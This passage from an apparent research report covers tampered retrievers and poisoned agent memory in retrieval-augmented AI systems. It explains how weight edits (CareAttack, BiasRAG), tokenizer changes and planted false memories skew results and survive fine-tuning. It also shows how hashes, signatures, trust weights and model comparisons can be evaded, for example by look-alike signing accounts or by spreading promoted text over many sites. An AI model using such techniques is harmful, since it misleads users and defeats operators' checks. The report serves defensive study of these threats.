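CareAttack has little effect on most ordinary queries because their vectors overlap little with the keys of the target queries. For the same reason, training on ordinary queries does little to undo the edit, so an attack that is well hidden in this sense also tends to be durable. If an ordinary query's vector x has length 1 and its overlap x·k with a target query's key k is 0.05, training on the ordinary query moves the target query only 5% as far as the ordinary one.

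This test may have favoured the attacker, because the adapter changed matrices in the attention layers and left the three edited matrices unchanged. Retraining every weight might remove more of the effect, but Liu and colleagues didn't try that, and they tested only one retriever.

Bagwe and colleagues report that BiasRAG also survived fine-tuning, with a score of 59.21 after 10 steps and 60.10 after 20. That test was very short. At the batch size they used to train the retriever, 20 steps cover 320 questions, and one pass through the 58,900 training questions in Natural Questions would take about 3,700 steps. The score before fine-tuning was again 59.20, so it is unclear whether this retriever had a backdoor to remove.

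### Trust scores for documents

Bagwe and colleagues also recommend, but did not test, scoring documents by how far the operator trusts them. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a version of this idea on agent memory, a store of past conversations and other notes that an AI agent can search. The study used an untampered retriever, so it is evidence about planted text and not about altered weights.

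The attack consisted of 360 plainly worded false statements, which made up 1.2% of the stored memories. They cut the share of questions the agent answered correctly from 85.0% to 30.0%. A screening system that was good at catching hidden instructions let all 360 through because they contained none. A filter that reads only the text can't tell that a plausible statement is false.

The system, which Karunanidhi's own company makes, labels each memory by the channel through which it arrived. It ranks memories by

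score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust,

plus some smaller terms. Trust is 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. The study found that false statements gained about 0.32 in similarity over the genuine evidence, because the attacker had worded them like the expected questions. The table applies the study's two pairs of weights to three invented memories.

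| Memory | Similarity | Score with wₛ = 0.60, wₜ = 0.15 | Score with wₛ = 0.45, wₜ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, from an untrusted channel | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| True, from a trusted channel | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| True, from an untrusted channel | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

With the weaker trust weight, the system's default, the false memory outranked the true one from the trusted channel. Accuracy under attack was 31.7%, within chance variation of the 30.0% measured without any defence. The stronger weight raised accuracy to 47.5%.

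The last row shows that, with the stronger weight, even an untrusted memory that matches the question perfectly ranks below a trusted one with a similarity of 0.50, which might be about something else. Karunanidhi tested this by removing the false statements and labelling the memories that held the answers as untrusted. With the stronger weight, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and none of those memories reached the agent for any of the 120 questions.

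Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight of this kind would work. The study measured only two weights, so one between them might work, but the reasoning is plausible. The attacker's advantage of 0.32 is about as large as the ordinary differences between memories, so a weight large enough to cancel that advantage would also outweigh those differences. A tampered retriever would make defense harder, because the attacker could raise the similarity of planted passages and lower that of competing passages.

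Karunanidhi instead proposes capping the share of the results that untrusted content may fill. If the cap were two places out of five, the system would fill at most two with the best untrusted passages and keep the other three for trusted ones. An attacker could not gain a third place by raising a passage's similarity, and useful untrusted passages could still appear. Karunanidhi has not built or tested such a cap.

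The CareAttack experiments roughly suggest that a cap of two untrusted passages would cut the planted passages in the top five from nearly five to two. But two may be enough for the attack to work. When Liu and colleagues planted passages on MS MARCO without editing the retriever, an average of 1.87 reached the top five, and Mistral-7B still gave the attacker's answer in 47% of cases. The cap also depends on correct labels, so it fails if the attacker gets text into a trusted source. And a tampered retriever would still determine which trusted passages fill the other three places, so it could leave out useful ones.

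### What a clean file, a hash and a signature prove

An operator can also check the model's files before using them. Some older file formats can contain program code that runs when somebody opens the file. Safer formats hold only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that scanners on the big model hubs look mainly for unsafe code, and that nothing checks whether the extra parts packaged with a republished model match the originals. A tampered retriever can easily pass both the file format check and the scan, because its altered weights are ordinary numbers.

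A hash is a short code computed from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, so an edit to 1.58% of the weights is as easy to detect as a replacement of all of them. But the user needs to compare the file's hash with one from a source the attacker doesn't control. If the attacker uploads a tampered model and lists its hash on the same page, the hashes will match.

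A digital signature ties the hashes to whoever holds a secret key. Under the OpenSSF Model Signing standard (OMS), which NVIDIA uses for its models, the publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list. The signature covers the configuration and tokenizer files as well as the weights, so it would expose the simplest attack by Vice and colleagues, which alters only the tokenizer.

The user still has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a tool that checks a model against both a signature and a claimed identity. An attacker can sign a tampered model under the name of a look-alike account, and the signature will be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that a verified signature confirms that the model is exactly what its creators intended, so a model whose creators deliberately gave it a backdoor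 would also pass verification.

| Check | What a pass proves | Tampering that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe file format | Opening the file will not run hidden code | Any change to the weights |
| Hub scan | The scanner found none of the threats it looks for | Any change to the weights |
| Hash | The file is identical to the one from which somebody computed the hash | Changes made before that |
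| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed exactly these files | Changes made by the signer, or before signing |

Signatures are most useful against an attacker who swaps the model just before deployment. If the system verifies the publisher's signature every time it loads the model, the swap will fail unless the attacker also has the publisher's signing key or can turn the check off. Signatures don't protect against a provider who tampers with its own retriever.

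### Signing on the major hubs

Model signing is recent. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a library for signing models of any format and size, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The same month, Google (2025) described plans to build signing into model hubs' upload process and into training software, so that developers would not have to change their code. By June, OpenSSF (2025) had credited contributors to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Intel and Red Hat, among others.

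OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), published in July, reports that two hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, had integrated OMS. It is less clear how widely signing has been adopted on Hugging Face, the hub that most descriptions of these attacks refer to. Even where a hub supports signing, some models may be unsigned, and users' software may not check signatures after a download.

Many people download altered copies of a model. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer, or merging an adapter into it, creates new files that the original publisher's signature doesn't cover. The person who made the copy can sign it, but users then have to trust that person as well.

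Google also wants to extend signing to datasets and to build tamper-proof records about each model on these signatures. Such records could speed up the search for every model trained on a dataset later found to contain poisoned examples. But they would not reveal a backdoor that the publisher had left out.

### Comparing a suspect retriever with another model

None of these checks examines how a model behaves, so an operator may want to compare the model with one known to be clean. The comparisons described here are possible in principle, but the studies of tampered retrievers did not test them as defences.

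An operator can compare hashes to check whether a checkpoint is an exact copy of a public model. If the hashes differ, the operator can subtract one set of weights from the other. For the Qwen3 retriever after CareAttack, the difference would be zero everywhere except in three matrices near the end of the network. The operator could then run many queries through both models and rank them by how far their embeddings moved. The formula for the edit implies that target queries should rank near the top, provided that the operator included them or similar ones. The repair step changes the same matrices again, which might make the targets harder to identify.

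An attacker can avoid this comparison by not claiming to offer a copy. In BiasRAG, the attacker advertises the encoder as specialized for a particular field. Legitimate training for that field would also change many of the weights, so a difference from the original would not show tampering.

Operators can also replace part of a model. Xiang and colleagues swapped CLIP's encoders to locate backdoors, and a swap can also remove one. BiasRAG changes only the question encoder, so an operator could restore the original without touching the stored passage embeddings. That would remove the backdoor and any real improvement in the attacker's version, but it would leave the planted passages, which cause much of the harm even with the original encoder. For CareAttack, the operator would have to replace the whole retriever and embed millions of passages again, because the retrievers in that study use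 the same weights for queries and passages.

An operator without the original model can compare its model's rankings with those of an unrelated retriever. Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that this would help more on MS MARCO than on HotpotQA. On MS MARCO, the edited Qwen3 retriever put an average of 4.84 planted passages in the top five, while the untouched BGE-M3 put 2.41 there, so the two lists for a target query would differ in at least two places on average. On HotpotQA the figures were 5.00 and 4.87, so the lists would look almost the same. A second retriever can reveal a change in the weights, but not planted text that any retriever would rank highly.

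Untampered retrievers also return different results from each other, so most alerts would be false, as they are for prompt detectors when triggers are rare. If two untampered retrievers returned very different top five results for 5% of queries, an attack on one query in 1,000 would account for only about 2% of the alerts.

The operator might learn more by adding up the exposure each website receives from each of the two retrievers over all the queries, to see which sites benefit. If a company's site normally appeared in the top five for 100 out of a million queries and the attack added another 1,000, its total would stand out clearly. An attacker could make the increase harder to spot by spreading the promoted text over many sites.

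### Cases outside research

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone outside research secretly using a tampered retriever or image generator to skew results. OpenSSF describes model tampering as a real risk, not a theoretical one, but that is a judgement about what could happen rather than a report of an incident.

Zhang and colleagues note that anyone can modify a downloaded model with little oversight, and that versions with weakened or removed safety training circulate in underground communities. People who download those versions generally want the change, whereas a skewed retriever works only if its users don't know about the skew.

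The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Hub scanners don't test rankings, and an operator who noticed a few odd results would probably blame the model's ordinary errors. But attackers often have easier options. Someone who wants a page to rank higher can reword it without touching the model, as PoisonedRAG does with planted passages. A shopping platform that wants to favour its own products can add a line of code that raises their scores.
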